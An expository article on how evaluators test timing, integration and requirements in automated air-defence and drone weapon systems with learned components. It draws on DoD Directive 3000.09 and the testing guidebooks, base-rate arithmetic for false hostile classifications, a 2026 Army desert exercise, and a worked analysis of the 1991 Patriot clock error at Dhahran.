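# Validating the timing and integration of automated weapon systems that contain learned components

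## The decision chain of an automated weapon and who tests it

An automated weapon system uses computers for some or all of the work between detecting an object and firing at it. Examples include land-based missile batteries, the guns and missiles that defend ships at short range, and armed uncrewed vehicles. Some have run for decades on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Newer ones may also contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. Either way, the system's many parts have to keep the same time, interpret messages the same way and have the same record of who has the authority to fire. Evaluators have to check this before the system encounters a real aircraft.

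The decision chain is the series of steps from sensor reading to engagement. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) outlines part of this chain. It lists functions that a machine may perform, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritising them and timing the shot.

### One object, from detection to assessment

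Take a generic air-defence battery with a radar, a control station and a few launchers, and suppose that an unknown object comes into range.

The radar receives an echo, and a signal processor turns it into a detection: a distance, a direction, a time stamp and an estimate of the measurement's uncertainty. Birds, rain and waves also return echoes, and the processor has to discard most of these. A learned component may do this filtering. Sensor errors, including errors in the time stamp, carry over into every later step. If the time stamp is off by half a second, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will appear 125 metres from its true position.

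Tracking joins successive detections into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. The tracker determines whether a new detection belongs to an object it already follows and predicts where that object will be at the next measurement. Conventional trackers do this with equations of motion, though a trained model might help match detections to objects in a crowded sky. The tracker outputs a track number, an estimate, the time the estimate applies to and a measure of confidence. If a second radar joins the network, the two radars may track the same aircraft under different numbers, and the operator then sees two aircraft.

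Classification assigns a type and an allegiance to the track. The evidence includes speed, height, flight path, the shape of the radar return and the reply to an IFF query (identification friend or foe, the radio exchange by which a friendly aircraft identifies itself). A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and a civilian one may carry no military equipment. Classification is the most natural step for a learned component because it resembles image recognition, which trained models do well. It is also the step at which the system may label a friendly or civilian object as an enemy, an error called a false hostile classification. If nobody catches the error, the result may be fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

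The software then ranks the threats. It estimates how soon each hostile track could reach whatever the battery defends, and proposes an order of engagement and a launcher for each. A learned component could produce the ranking, but even a simple formula can rank threats badly if it discards the classifier's uncertainty. For example, if the classifier gives the object a 60 per cent chance of being hostile but the message format allows only "hostile", "friendly" or "unknown", the ranking step treats a weak guess the same as a near certainty.

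An operator or the software decides whether to fire, within the rules of engagement that commanders have set. A decision to fire produces an order against one track number. A learned component can influence the decision without making it, because an operator with a few seconds and a screen of ranked threats depends heavily on what the earlier steps put on that screen.

During engagement, the launcher fires and the missile flies towards a predicted meeting point. It may receive updates from the ground and use its own seeker for the last stretch. If the seeker contains a trained recogniser, a second classifier is now assessing the object, using different evidence from the first. The track number must still refer to the object that the operator approved. When two aircraft cross paths, a tracker can swap their numbers, and the order would then apply to the wrong aircraft.

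The last step is assessment. Sensors, sometimes with a trained model to interpret their data, indicate whether the interceptor hit, and the result goes back to tracking and ranking. A wrong assessment leads the system to fire a second missile at debris or leave a live threat off the threat list.

### Who selects the target

Operators can run such a chain in several modes, and usage varies between manufacturers and services. In manual operation, people classify the object, select it as a target and order the shot, though computers still track it. In semi-automatic operation, the software handles each step up to a recommendation, then holds fire until an operator consents. In automatic operation, the software proceeds to fire unless an operator intervenes.

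Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. It calls a system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, which let a person stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track, identify and rank those targets by itself, and decide when to fire.

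The classification depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as one, but not a type or model of aircraft. An operator who enables automatic fire against anything that matches a cruise missile has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the battery is operating as a supervised autonomous weapon system. The same battery can be semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in another. The difference has legal and bureaucratic consequences, since some autonomous systems need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

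The Department classes homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximise the probability that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. The category therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, so inspecting the missile alone is not enough to determine it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator" and that the 2023 version dropped "human". The newer version still defines an operator as a person, so the change in meaning looks slight.

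This wording dates from January 2023, and a newer text may supersede it. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews after that. The debate over what to change bears on where testing should stop. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the definition as if it covered only the drone or missile. They want it to include the software that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and directs the weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing terms need only an update.

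For an evaluator, Bondar and Mande have the stronger argument on substance, whatever the drafters do with the text. Five of the seven steps above can take place in software on the ground, and a test of the missile alone would miss them. Their paper also shows how loosely the terms are used. They write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

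### Written rules and learned behaviour

A weapon's mode and its category under the directive don't show how its software works. A gun that automatically fires at any fast inbound object, using rules that programmers wrote decades ago, is an autonomous weapon system. A neural network that identifies aircraft for an operator, who then selects one, is part of a semi-autonomous system. The network is harder to test, even though the gun has more authority.

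The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes "procedural AI" from machine learning. Procedural AI programs follow rules that people wrote and can read, and the guidebook treats them as "just software", to which standard software testing applies. In machine learning, developers don't write rules for the answer. They show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and this process adjusts the model's parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the inputs and outputs.

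Suppose a written rule labels a track hostile if it flies faster than a set speed and does not answer IFF. A tester can read the rule and test just above and just below that speed, where the behaviour changes. A trained classifier also has such boundaries, but they are not written down and may lie where a tester would not expect them. The Department of Defense guidebook lists reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, including unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and a complex dependence on the training data. Passing a set of tests therefore supports weaker conclusions about cases between and beyond those tested. Developers also tend to change these systems quickly, so the version in the field may differ from the one that passed.

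Software without learned components can also fail dangerously. Patriot systems ran on hand-written rules, yet a timing error in one battery let a Scud missile through in 1991, and Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Learned components add to the difficulties that those systems already had.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far such components have entered the chain. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The uses included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so trained models are being used in classification and close to the decision. Six of the ten officials said their teams had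 identified risks in operational use.

### Built as specified, wrong for the job

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation", but its glossary defines neither term. In ordinary engineering use, verification means checking whether the product matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it is right for its intended use.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between verification and validation. A port authority wants protection against small attack drones. The specification requires a system that detects any small drone within three kilometres, labels it hostile and recommends an engagement within two seconds, in at least 95 of 100 trials. The contractor trains a classifier, and the system succeeds in 98 of 100 trials, with an average time of 1.1 seconds. It passes verification. In its first week at the port, it recommends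 shooting down a police drone twice and a surveyor's drone once. It correctly recognised each as a small drone, but the specification treats every small drone as hostile, and most drones at this port are friendly. The system therefore fails validation, and more training on the same labels would only make it repeat the error more consistently.

The directive's wording leaves room for this mistake. The Department of Defense calls for testing to "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements", but a tester who checks only against the design requirements has verified the system without validating it. Elsewhere, the Department requires systems to work as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adversaries who adapt. The port system would have failed that standard on its first day.

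The port case is a requirement mismatch, in which the system meets a specification that does not describe the conditions of use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a common problem and warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. A timing failure occurs when an output arrives after its deadline (the latest moment at which it is still useful or safe) or when two parts of the system record different times for the same measurement. An integration failure occurs when each part works alone but the combined system does not. For example, one program may send a distance in metres that the next reads as feet, or "unknown" may mean "wait" in the classifier and "not friendly" in the ranking software. These kinds of failure can overlap. If two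 radars have clocks half a second apart, the timing fault may stay invisible until somebody connects them.

Holding fire is not a general solution to these failures. The Department defines failure as any loss of intended function, so a battery that lets a missile through has also failed. The Department also states that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, not that the system never engages. Somebody therefore has to set a number for the acceptable level before testers can pass or fail anything.

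### Who tests what

Contractors test first, checking each part and then the assembled product against the contract. They know the code and the training data better than later testers do, but they also want the product to pass.

Developmental testers work for the government and test while the design can still change. They look for faults, measure limits and check the specification independently. Both guidebooks address them in particular, and the one on AI recommends that they start early, because developers retrain a model many times and each round can move it away from what its users need. Operational testers then give the finished system to typical users in realistic conditions and judge whether those users can do their job with it. The emphasis therefore shifts from verification to validation, but the division is loose. For example, a developmental tester could have made the trials unnecessary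 by asking the port authority who else flies drones there.

Oversight is also split under the directive. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees those for operational testing and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. The military services carry out the tests and continue to monitor for changes that require new ones.

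The Department of Defense makes the Under Secretary responsible for concrete, testable requirements for all "non-AI elements" of these weapons, and makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing the AI capabilities. The two are supposed to work together on common tools and on requirements that put the Department's AI principles into practice. But their duties are divided at the point where a learned component connects to the rest of the chain, and the service that owns the weapon has to make sure that somebody tests the two parts together.

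The GAO's survey gives some reason to doubt that this always happens. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and that four said their requirements did not align with the Department's tenets for responsible AI. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

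## Writing requirements that match the conditions of use

The port authority could have avoided its requirement mismatch by writing down the conditions of use, including friendly drones, before setting any performance figures. Engineers call these conditions the operating envelope. It covers the targets, traffic, weather, running time and load the system has to handle, and each performance figure in the specification applies within it.

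### From the mission to the envelope

Much of an envelope comes from ordinary questions about the place and the job. At the port, two weeks of radar recordings would show how many drones fly each day and how fast. The harbour office has weather records, and the police and survey firms know their own flight times. The table below gives example answers, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Loose wording | Wording a tester can use |
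|---|---|---|
| Target speed | "Small drones" | 0 to 45 metres per second, including drones that hover |
| Friendly traffic | Absent | Up to 200 friendly flights a day, and perhaps one attack a year |
| Running time | "Continuous operation" | 30 days without a restart |
| Heat | "All weather" | Air at 45 °C, equipment in direct sun, for six hours |
| Lost communications | "Resilient links" | Any one radar link down for up to 60 seconds, several times a day |
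| Load | "Multiple targets" | 40 tracks at once, up to 10 of them hostile |

The lower limit on drone speed matters as much as the upper one. Trackers often discard slow returns to filter out birds and waves, which can also remove a hovering drone. At the upper limit, a drone covers the three kilometres to the port in 67 seconds, so the whole chain must finish within that time. Some faults grow with the hours since the last restart, so a one-day test won't reveal them. A computer that meets a two-second limit with five tracks may exceed it with forty.

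Conditions also interact. A busy processor gives off more heat, and many processors slow down when they get hot. A system could pass a heat test while idle and a load test in a cool room, then fail under heavy load on a hot day. Testing three levels of each of the six conditions would take 729 combinations, which is too many for live trials, so requirements writers have to decide which combinations the mission makes likely or dangerous.

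Requirements are easier to meet when the operating envelope is narrow, so both supplier and buyer have a reason to shrink it. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense warns that restricting the operating conditions to make requirements easier to state may leave those requirements inadequate. It also accepts that nobody can know the details of every scenario when writing the requirements. The system will therefore leave its envelope sooner or later, and the specification has to cover how it behaves when that happens.

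Some conditions are missing because people never thought to write them down. The Department points out that a concept of operations (the description of how a unit will use a system) traditionally leaves many assumptions unstated because human readers can infer them. For example, a guard at the port who saw a surveyor holding a tablet under a drone would infer that the surveyor was flying the drone. The designer of an automated system needs that inference written down, along with the evidence for it that the sensors can supply.

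### What makes a requirement testable

The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. A team of systems engineers with no background in autonomy might write that the arm shall not contact objects and that the arm shall grasp the tool. These requirements contradict each other because the tool is an object. The team might then list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that may enter the workspace. Or it might delete the behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with little idea of what the arm should do.

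A weapon's specification can go wrong in the same ways. "The system shall not recommend engaging friendly drones" and "the system shall recommend engaging every drone that enters the inner harbour" conflict when a friendly police drone enters the harbour. If the specification identifies friendly drones by model, an attacker who buys a listed model will be treated as friendly.

The Department advises writers to state what the system should do, and to leave out how it should do it unless the method matters. Writers should also set the minimum capability needed, use measurable goals where they can, record the operating constraints they have assumed, and define which decisions the system makes. The last item is easy to skip, but if it's unclear from the specification whether the software or the operator decides that a track is hostile, a tester can't tell which of them made the error when a label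 is wrong.

Requirements should leave out the method, including whether to use AI. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense calls the use of AI a design choice that should not be an explicit capability requirement. At the port, the cheapest improvement might be to have the police and surveyors fit identification transmitters to their drones. A contract that requires an "AI-enabled classifier" steers the designer away from that solution and towards a component that is harder to test.

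Comparisons with people make poor requirements too. "Detects targets as well as humans" leaves open whether the standard is the best human or an average one, and whether the comparison concerns peak or typical performance. People's performance also varies from hour to hour, and a trained model's sensitivity to small changes makes the comparison even harder. A better requirement would instead specify the recordings, the viewing conditions and the number of correct detections.

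Some requirements come from policy and are harder to quantify. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Department says that this requirement will have to become a testable hypothesis, but does not supply one. One possible hypothesis is that an operator with a normal workload, shown a friendly drone labelled as hostile, will refuse consent before the firing deadline in at least 95 of 100 trials. This covers only part of what "judgement" means, but a test could show it to be false. The guidebook says that quantifiable metrics for the Department's AI principles are not well established, which may partly explain why four of the ten officials in the GAO's survey reported requirements out of line with its tenets.

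A requirement can also be useless because nobody can afford to test it, even if it is testable in principle. The Department wants testers to check feasibility and cost while the wording can still change. Testing a requirement about rare errors can be very expensive.

### Rare enemies and many friends

The 2003 campaign in Iraq gives realistic figures for an air-defence example, with about 41,000 friendly sorties (flights by a single aircraft) and 9 enemy missiles. Suppose a classifier labels all nine missiles correctly and mislabels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as hostile, which sounds like a very low error rate.

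The expected number of false alarms is the number of friendly sorties multiplied by the error rate: 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1. Over the campaign, the operators would see about 13 hostile labels, 9 true and 4 false. Nearly a third of the hostile labels would be wrong (4.1 ÷ 13.1 = 31 per cent), even though the classifier labels 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly sorties correctly. This is due to the base rate, or how common each kind of object is. Friendly sorties outnumber missiles by more than 4,500 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms relative to the nine missiles.

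If commanders will accept an average of 0.1 false alarms per campaign of this size, or one every ten campaigns, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than 0.1 ÷ 41,000, or about 2.4 in a million. The table assumes that the classifier correctly identifies all nine missiles and that errors on different sorties are independent.

| False hostile rate per sortie | Expected false alarms | Share of hostile labels that are wrong | Chance of at least one false alarm |
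|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% | Nearly certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | Nearly certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 98% |
| 2.4 in a million | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |

An accuracy percentage does not show any of this. A program that labels every object friendly would miss every missile but still be right about 41,000 of 41,009 objects, an accuracy of 99.98 per cent. The classifier with 4 false alarms and no misses scores 99.99 per cent, only about a hundredth of a percentage point higher.

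Accuracy also depends on the mix of objects in the test. Suppose a contractor tests a classifier on equal numbers of friendly aircraft and missiles, and it labels 99 per cent of each correctly. The contractor can truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy, but in the campaign the same classifier would produce 410 false alarms, and 98 per cent of its hostile labels would be wrong.

The specification should therefore give two rates, one for false hostile labels and one for missed threats. Both must come from the same setting of the classifier. Most classifiers output a score, and the designer chooses the threshold the score must reach for an object to be labeled "hostile". Raising the threshold produces fewer false hostile labels but more missed threats, so if a supplier measured each rate at its own best threshold, no single setting would achieve both.

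The limit also depends on whether it is stated per sortie or per track. One sortie may produce several tracks, because radars lose an aircraft and find it again. If each sortie produced five tracks, the limit per track would fall to about 0.5 in a million. Some sorties would never come near a battery, which would loosen the limit for those that did. Errors also tend to cluster, because every battery that an aircraft with a broken transponder passes may flag it as suspicious. An average over the campaign could hide a serious danger to one aircraft type or on one return route, so the specification may need separate limits for such groups.

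Showing a rate of 2.4 in a million by trials alone would take more than a million sorties without an error, about thirty campaigns of this size. The designers can instead divide the requirement among the steps of the decision chain. If the classifier errs once in 10,000 sorties and a separate check catches about 98 per cent of those errors, the combined rate meets the limit. But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the check does not fail in the same cases as the classifier. A missing IFF reply could mislead both, so the requirement should specify that they use different evidence.

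### Extra requirements for a learned component

For a learned component, the buyer needs requirements on the training data as well as on the behaviour.

The first requirement should be that the classifier labels the type of object and a later step, which can use flight plans, transmitters and behaviour, assigns allegiance. At the port, relabelling the police drones as friendly would help only a little, because an attacker can fly the same model and a picture of a drone does not show who is flying it. The labels must also have a lower error rate than the one the buyer wants to measure in the classifier. If one label in 1,000 in the test set is wrong, the test cannot confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

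The data should cover the system's operating conditions, including the port's own cranes and haze, dusk as well as noon, and the friendly drones that fly there. The contractor also has to keep training and test data separate. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so putting some in the training set and others in the test set would make the model look more accurate than it is. Assigning all the footage from each flight to one set or the other avoids this problem.

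Test staff can't tell from a finished model how the contractor divided the data, how it produced any synthetic data, or how successive versions of the model performed. The Department of Defense therefore advises them to help write the contract, so that they can ask for this information. Contractors may regard it as intellectual property and charge for it. The Department suggests inviting bids with different levels of disclosure, so that the buyer can weigh the price of the information against the testing it would save. This is sensible, but the buyer has to do it before signing the contract, because it will have much less bargaining power afterward.

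The specification should next define the domain of valid inputs, meaning the data for which the component's outputs count as usable. Conventional software can reject a speed of minus 40 or a missing time stamp, but a trained classifier will usually label any picture it receives, even one of something absent from its training data. Range checks can miss such a picture because every pixel may have a legal value. The specification should therefore describe the domain in terms of conditions that testers can reproduce, such as distance, light, camera type and weather, and also in a form that software can check while the system runs.

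The system also needs a defined response to inputs outside that domain. For the port, the requirement might be that the classifier reports "outside valid domain" within half a second, the display keeps the track, the software withdraws any recommendation to fire, and the operator gets an alert. All the later steps have to interpret the report the same way. The Department of Defense asks for clear responsibilities and interfaces between the autonomy software, the fault-management software and runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor can replace a complex component's output with a safe one. Without clear responsibilities, each team may assume that another team's software handles the unfamiliar input.

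The requirements should also limit how often the system may declare itself outside its domain. A classifier that did so on every hazy morning would rarely endanger a police drone, but it would leave the port undefended on those mornings.

### Heat, wind and lost links in the Mojave

A large US Army exercise demonstrated envelope problems in July 2026. Project Convergence Capstone 6 ran for ten days at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, where nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against a live opposing force. The exercise centred on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network that combines data from many units for commanders.

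Some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data, so soldiers cooled the antennas with wet T-shirts, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes overheated servers, batteries that would not recharge, and drones that operators lost in strong wind or behind rocky peaks.

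The best first-hand account, DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), shows how these conditions combined. An infantryman said that Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated the longer he flew it, which limited flight time. Scouts from the plains of Colorado lost connections behind ridges higher than those at home, and sometimes had to carry an antenna uphill to regain them, which could expose their position. One team set out with 11 batteries for a single drone and settled on two because of the weight. An endurance figure for one flight on a fresh battery is a poor guide to how long such a team can keep watch.

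Soldiers flew the drones well short of their advertised limits, partly because of heat. The infantryman had flown the Bolt-M less than half of its listed range of more than 12 miles. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they also shared the airspace with other aircraft and had limited windows to fly, so they chose more flights at shorter distances. The short flights don't show that the drones were unable to go further.

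The temperature at the Mojave exercise site is uncertain. Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, who directed the exercise, told Breaking Defense (2026) beforehand that it had recently reached 106 °F (41 °C) there. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* gives a peak of 50.5 °C, citing the Telegraph. Both figures may be right for different days or places. A heat requirement has to state where the temperature is measured, since equipment in direct sun can get much hotter than the air.

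The faults Minval Politika lists don't support its claim that American AI systems had proved incapable of fighting. They concern cooling, power, radio links and wind, and would have affected a drone with no trained model. *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal report, from Sky News Arabia, says that during the exercise soldiers flew drones for limited periods without full use of their autonomous functions or AI tools. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves from the video, though some drones offered automatic tracking. The published accounts therefore give almost no evidence of how well the learned components classified objects.

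Hardware problems can still affect a learned component's results. DefenseScoop described a scout asking for desert dust to be wiped off a drone's lens before a flight. A person can recognise a dirty picture, but a classifier trained on clean images may mislabel it. An overheated terminal could deliver a correct track too late to use. To distinguish hardware faults from model errors, evaluators need the model's inputs and the state of the equipment from the same moment. The Army's evaluators did something similar for NGC2 by matching soldiers' complaints with the system's digital logs. This was harder for the drones because the Army kept contractors out of the training area and the operators were still learning. The maker of one drone called a soldier's report of a 30-second delay "suspect".

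The Army's defenders reply that such exercises exist to find faults. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said that this one let the Army test companies' claims about their products, Sky News Arabia reports. The Army had already said before the exercise that it wanted to see how NGC2 worked in the heat before awarding further contracts. Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) recounts that the Army chose Yuma, Arizona, for an earlier Project Convergence in 2020 because temperatures there reached 120 °F (49 °C), and that its leaders hoped to show a willingness to fail in public.

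The reply is right about the exercise, since an army that tested only in mild weather would deserve more criticism, but it explains less about the requirements. Desert heat was a known condition after Yuma, and Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense that officials knew some of the commercial equipment's limits in advance. They had chosen commercial products for speed and price. Taylor wants to see what soldiers can do with new procedures before the Army pays "quadruple the cost" for tougher equipment.

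That can be a sound choice if the procedure becomes part of the requirement. A wet T-shirt works only while the unit has cold water and a soldier free to walk out to the antenna. The Army could require a terminal to sustain a stated data rate for a stated number of hours at 45 °C, with the crew using the issued cooling method, and test it with an ordinary crew under attack. Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's purchases of command systems, similarly said that procedures appeal to him if they are simple to teach and don't detract from the mission.

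The timing of the Army's decision is harder to defend. On 29 July, the last day of the exercise, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force, according to its own account in DVIDS's *Army leaders*. The division's commander described the system there as "functional but not optimized". Military officials credit its data-sharing with cutting the time for planning missions and briefing units by two thirds, so the Army had reason to go ahead. But the overheated Starlink terminals were part of the equipment being tested for NGC2, and nearly two weeks after the announcement DefenseScoop reported that the Army's evaluators were still working out what the exercise had shown about the system's limits.

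## Checking clocks and deadlines

Soldiers in the Mojave could tell when a terminal had overheated, but a timing fault may give operators no sign until the system misses a target. This happened to a US Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on the evening of 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse the Army was using as a barracks. The attack killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. According to *Casualty management* (1999), a medical study of the attack, the strike accounted for more than a third of the US soldiers killed in the war.

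### The clock error at Dhahran

The fullest official account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5. By the evening of the attack, the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base had been running for more than 100 hours. Both target speed and running time therefore exceeded what the designers had assumed. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* that GAO does not say whether the written requirements limited the running time.

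When the radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the battery's computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system found nothing there and treated the original detection as a false alarm. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that relies partly on reporting in Aviation Week, states that the Dhahran crew saw no sign of the missile, although they were expecting it because a unit further forward had tracked it.

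The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To predict a position, the computer had to multiply this count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where 0.1 has an endless expansion (0.000110011001100...), as one third does in decimal. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so the computer cut the expansion off after 23 binary places. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small.

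The error in the computed time is the running time multiplied by 2⁻²⁰, or divided by 1,048,576. For 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds:

360,000 s ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 s

Multiplying this error by the target's speed gives the error in position. The third column below gives GAO's figures for a Scud, and the last column applies the same clock errors to a Mach 2 aircraft.

| Running time | Error in computed time | Range-gate shift, Scud | Range-gate shift, Mach 2 aircraft |
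|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 18 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 46 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 230 m |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which takes about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large.

GAO's figures are not quite consistent. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, but the report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed the shift would be about 575 metres. GAO probably calculated the shift from the higher speed of Iraq's extended-range Scud. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, puts that speed at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second (about 1,980 to 2,195 metres per second). The difference did not matter at Dhahran,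 where the missile was far outside the gate at either speed. It would matter when setting a limit on running time, because at the slower speed the gate takes about 24 hours to shift by 137 metres.

### Why the error did not cancel

The clock error alone does not explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar detections. Suppose two detections occur one second apart after the computer has run for 100 hours. If it converts both clock readings with the same slightly small constant, both times are about 0.3433 seconds too low, but the interval between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second. At 2,000 metres per second, that moves the predicted position by two millimetres.

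Skeel noticed this problem and made further inquiries. He learned that when programmers adapted the 20-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the new routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate earlier time from an accurate later one:

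accurate later time − inaccurate earlier time = 1 s + 0.3433 s = 1.3433 s

The computer therefore placed the range gate 687 metres too far along the missile's path, where the missile would be a third of a second later. The errors would have cancelled if the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere, and would have been negligible if they had used the new one everywhere.

Skeel's account is more convincing than GAO's because it explains why the errors failed to cancel, which GAO's does not, and arrives at the same 0.3433 seconds. However, Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO's report does not mention the added routine. Later accounts often omit his explanation. For example, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the failure to rounding errors that accumulated as the system ran.

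An engineer who blames rounding will ask for a more precise value of 0.1, which only postpones the failure if the conversions still disagree. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) calculates that rounding 0.1 to the nearest available value, instead of truncating it, would have reduced the error after 100 hours to 0.086 seconds. That is a quarter of the actual error, but it still exceeds the 0.0687 seconds at which, according to GAO, a Scud would be outside the gate.

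Ladkin identifies two design faults. The program represented time poorly, and it used time since start-up when tracking required only the time elapsed between detections. He argues that correcting either fault would have prevented the error. For example, the program could have subtracted the whole-number clock count at one detection from the count at the next, then converted the difference to seconds. For detections a second apart, the result would have been accurate to about a millionth of a second, however long the system had been running.

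Modern computers keep many more digits, but the rounding error in a stored time still grows as the stored value gets larger. *Numerical Error in Interplanetary Orbit Determination Software* (2019) examined software that counts seconds from the year 2000. The maximum rounding error doubles each time the count passes a power of two, and between 2008 and 2017 it was about 30 nanoseconds. For a spacecraft moving at 30 kilometres per second, this is about two millimetres of measured distance. An air-defence battery could ignore an error that small, but evaluators should first calculate the error for the longest permitted running time.

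### Two weeks of warning

The Army had evidence of the drift before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. They considered the Israeli case unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

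On 21 February, the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate a limit, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20 per cent in 8 hours, it shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours.

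An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent. A restart set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so three a day would have taken each battery offline for less than five minutes in total. The risk is that a battery cannot engage anything while it restarts, and the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* records that the only other battery in range that evening was out of action. A gap of 90 seconds is still far better than a battery that cannot track Scuds at all.

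Saǧlam reports that the cassettes with the corrected software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. The Scud struck at 8:32 p.m. on 25 February. The software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

Performance data from American batteries might have revealed the drift. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided not to use the Army's portable ones because they believed that a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. They had some reason for concern, since Saǧlam describes a malfunction that appeared just after somebody plugged one in. Israeli commanders used recorders on the systems they controlled and passed the data to the US Army. The Army could have found out whether the risk was real by testing a recorder on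 a battery that was out of service. The lack of records also made the failure harder to explain afterwards. One officer initially said that the Scud had tumbled, and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported the finding of a computer fault only about three months later.

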